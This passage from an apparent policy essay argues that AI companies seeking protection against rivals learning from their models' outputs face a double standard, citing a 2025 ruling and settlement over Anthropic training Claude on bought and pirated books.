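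Many people also see a double standard, because the companies asking for protection trained their own models on other people's writing, often without permission. In 2025, a federal judge ruled that Anthropic's use of lawfully bought books to train Claude was fair use, but that its collection of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' claims. Providers can answer that reading a published book differs from opening thousands of fraudulent accounts, but that supports a law against fraud better than a right to control everything a rival learns from a model's output.
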